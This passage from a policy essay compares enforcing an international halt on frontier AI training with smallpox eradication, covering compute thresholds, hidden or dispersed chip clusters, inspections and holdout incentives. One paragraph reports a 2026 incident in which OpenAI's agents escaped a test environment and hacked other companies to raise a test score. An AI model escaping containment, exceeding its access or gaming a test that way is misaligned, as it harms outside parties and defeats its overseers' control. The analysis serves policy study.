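| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time after two years of threefold falls | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
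|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 3 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 10 months | 1 month | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | 11 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 130 kW | 79 years | 9 years | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 21 kW | 495 years | 55 years | Difficult |

Most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, which satellites can see and whose power lines are hard to disguise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with capacities above 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect one by one. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious, concluding that hiding even 100,000 H100s would be difficult but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

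The table also shows how quickly the problem could get worse. If the computation required keeps falling threefold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need only 100 in a little over four years. The monitoring threshold would have to fall at the same rate, dropping from 16 chips to a single chip in two and a half years. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a cluster with the same computing capacity would draw a tenth as much electricity after five years.

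This depends on research continuing. The threefold fall came from a large worldwide effort that an isolated group could hardly match. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, though they say they regret having to restrict research. Such a ban would be hard to verify, because a new approach might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A single discovery can also have a large effect. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold, or nearly two years of normal progress.

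After two years, the holdout in the example could match today's 10²⁶-operation model but not the newest models of that time. It would not threaten the lead of companies that had kept going. But a holdout matters more the better everyone else complies, because it could catch up with companies that had stopped and then overtake them.

### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

According to Scher and colleagues, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 100 to 1,000 clusters of the size in the example. At 2025 prices, 1,000 chips cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford. This is the best evidence that chips get past export controls. But China has ports, power stations and engineers, and a shipment to a war zone would be much less useful to whoever received it.

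A holdout can rent chips over the internet instead of owning them, and then the user's location hardly matters. Anyone with a good connection could run a training job in another country, whether from a rebel-held town or from a city. Under the draft agreement, non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, and members could later ban such rentals. Monitoring would work only if inspectors could tell a forbidden job from a permitted one.

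The owner of 1,000 chips could also spread them over 63 sites, with no more than 16 at each. The draft counts them as one cluster if they have very fast links or work on the same job, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected. Scher and colleagues accept that dangerous training would be much harder to prevent if it could run on many small, dispersed clusters.

Openly released models are the hardest of these to control. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. Nobody can recall the copies, so the draft lets people use existing models but bans further training that uses more than 10²³ operations. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s, the most an owner may keep without monitoring, would reach that limit in about 73 days. Inspectors would have little chance of noticing a violation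 on that scale.

A downloaded model is the closest thing in AI to smallpox in a remote camp. Someone can keep a copy almost anywhere with electricity, so closing every known data centre would not eliminate it. The danger depends on how capable the released models are, so an agreement would have to take effect before developers released a dangerous one.

### Non-members and concealment

The draft agreement is meant to put countries that refuse to join at a disadvantage. Only members could own AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members would normally not sell either to non-members. Scher and colleagues expect the combined influence of the United States and China, with sanctions where necessary, to bring in nearly every country. Members would also spy on non-members.

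If all that failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft allows them only as a last resort, requires them to be proportionate and to end when the threat does, and forbids permanent occupation. The smallpox campaign had no similar measures, because WHO could not force a government to act and military force could not have ended an outbreak.

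Force would be easiest to use against a data centre in territory without a government, where there is no air force to defend it and less risk of a wider war. Using force against a nuclear-armed state could be catastrophic. The threat of force, which is the draft's final sanction, is therefore most credible against the holdouts least able to build advanced AI.

To prevent concealment, members would have to declare all their clusters within 120 days. A suggested timetable gives authorities 10 days to find clusters above 1,000 H100s and 100 days to find those above 100. The draft assumes about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, which is faster than in the example above. At that speed, 1,000 chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 11.7 days and 100 chips in 117 days, so authorities who met the deadlines would find clusters of these sizes shortly before they reached it. Smallpox teams similarly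 had to reach an outbreak before the next round of infections. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in under three hours, so governments would have to know about it before the agreement began.

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The first smallpox commission had a comparable weakness, since Brazil insisted on a Brazilian chairman when its own record was under review. The draft agreement partly makes up for this veto by having both powers gather their own intelligence and share in everything the agreement's technical staff learn.

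Insiders might be a better source. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers legal protection and asylum for themselves and their families. They make payment only optional because it could look like paying people to betray their countries. In many parts of Somalia, people hoping for a reward reported two-thirds of the smallpox outbreaks, which suggests payment is worth considering. But an engineer at a secret military site would risk far more than a herder who reported a rash, and would need a larger incentive.

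### Ungoverned land, a secretive state or a company

Ungoverned land is poorly suited to dangerous AI development. An armed group could perhaps keep a small computing cluster running, but it would have to import the chips, fuel and experts, all of which outsiders can watch or intercept. Such territory is more useful as a smuggling route, or as a remote site for a foreign government that supplies everything.

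A state has many more ways to hide a project. It can put a data centre on a military base, falsify customs records and keep inspectors away from power stations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could power 100,000 H100s without drawing on the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a determined state could plausibly build a data centre under the sea, though the expense and delay would make sense only if secrecy were the main aim. The project would be easiest to detect during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and few ships lay the power cables.

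In 1976 Somalia hid most of its smallpox patients from WHO staff working in the same city, with far fewer resources than a government running a secret AI project would have. An AI project would involve many more people who might talk, but the government would also try harder to keep it secret, because it would be protecting a military or economic advantage and not just its reputation.

A company inside a member state would already have the building, chips, power and staff, so it would have to lie only about what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. It also warns that the effects on society might take longer to appear if a violator used its AI only internally, for example for AI research. Outsiders would see no sign of a model that never left the company,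 whereas any visitor could recognise a smallpox patient's rash.

The most serious known incident of 2026 began inside such a company. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. OpenAI had not intended the attack, and there was no international agreement for it to break. Even if there had been one, monitoring only for deliberate violations in distant places would have missed the incident.

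A government that wanted to enforce the rules could inspect and punish companies on its own soil. The hardest case is therefore a state that hides a project, whether its own or a domestic company's. As of late 2026, the countries whose refusal matters most are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

### What holders of AI stand to gain

Nobody profited from keeping smallpox. A government might think eradication a low priority or be ashamed of its cases, but it lost nothing when the disease disappeared. AI, by contrast, brings its owners money, scientific results and military power. Axios compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. The temptation to continue also grows as others stop, because the last developer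 would have no competitors.

Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would destroy everyone, including its makers, so no one would gain by building it. If they are right and governments believe them, a holdout has as little reason to continue development as Somalia had to keep smallpox. But this restrains only those who are convinced. Any minister could see smallpox patients, whereas the worst predicted harm from AI has not happened, and many people who work on AI doubt that it will.

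Amodei objects to a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that careful developers can make it safe. He has an interest in the matter, since Anthropic would lose heavily from a halt, but the first objection is still serious. If most countries obeyed and a secretive dictatorship did not, the agreement would give that dictatorship the lead. Scher and colleagues also concede that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

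How much damage a single holdout does depends on the agreement's aim. If the aim is to keep anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, the agreement fails completely if even one party builds it before then. Scher and colleagues apply this standard when they point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

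An agreement meant to gain time is less fragile. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk. If both are right, the United States and China could gain most of the time Amodei wants without controlling anyone else. The catch-up estimate may already be out of date, since AI now does more of the research and could help a latecomer catch up faster. But a delay would still have some value even if a holdout eventually ended it, whereas the rest of the world had to keep vaccinating against smallpox as long as one country still had it.
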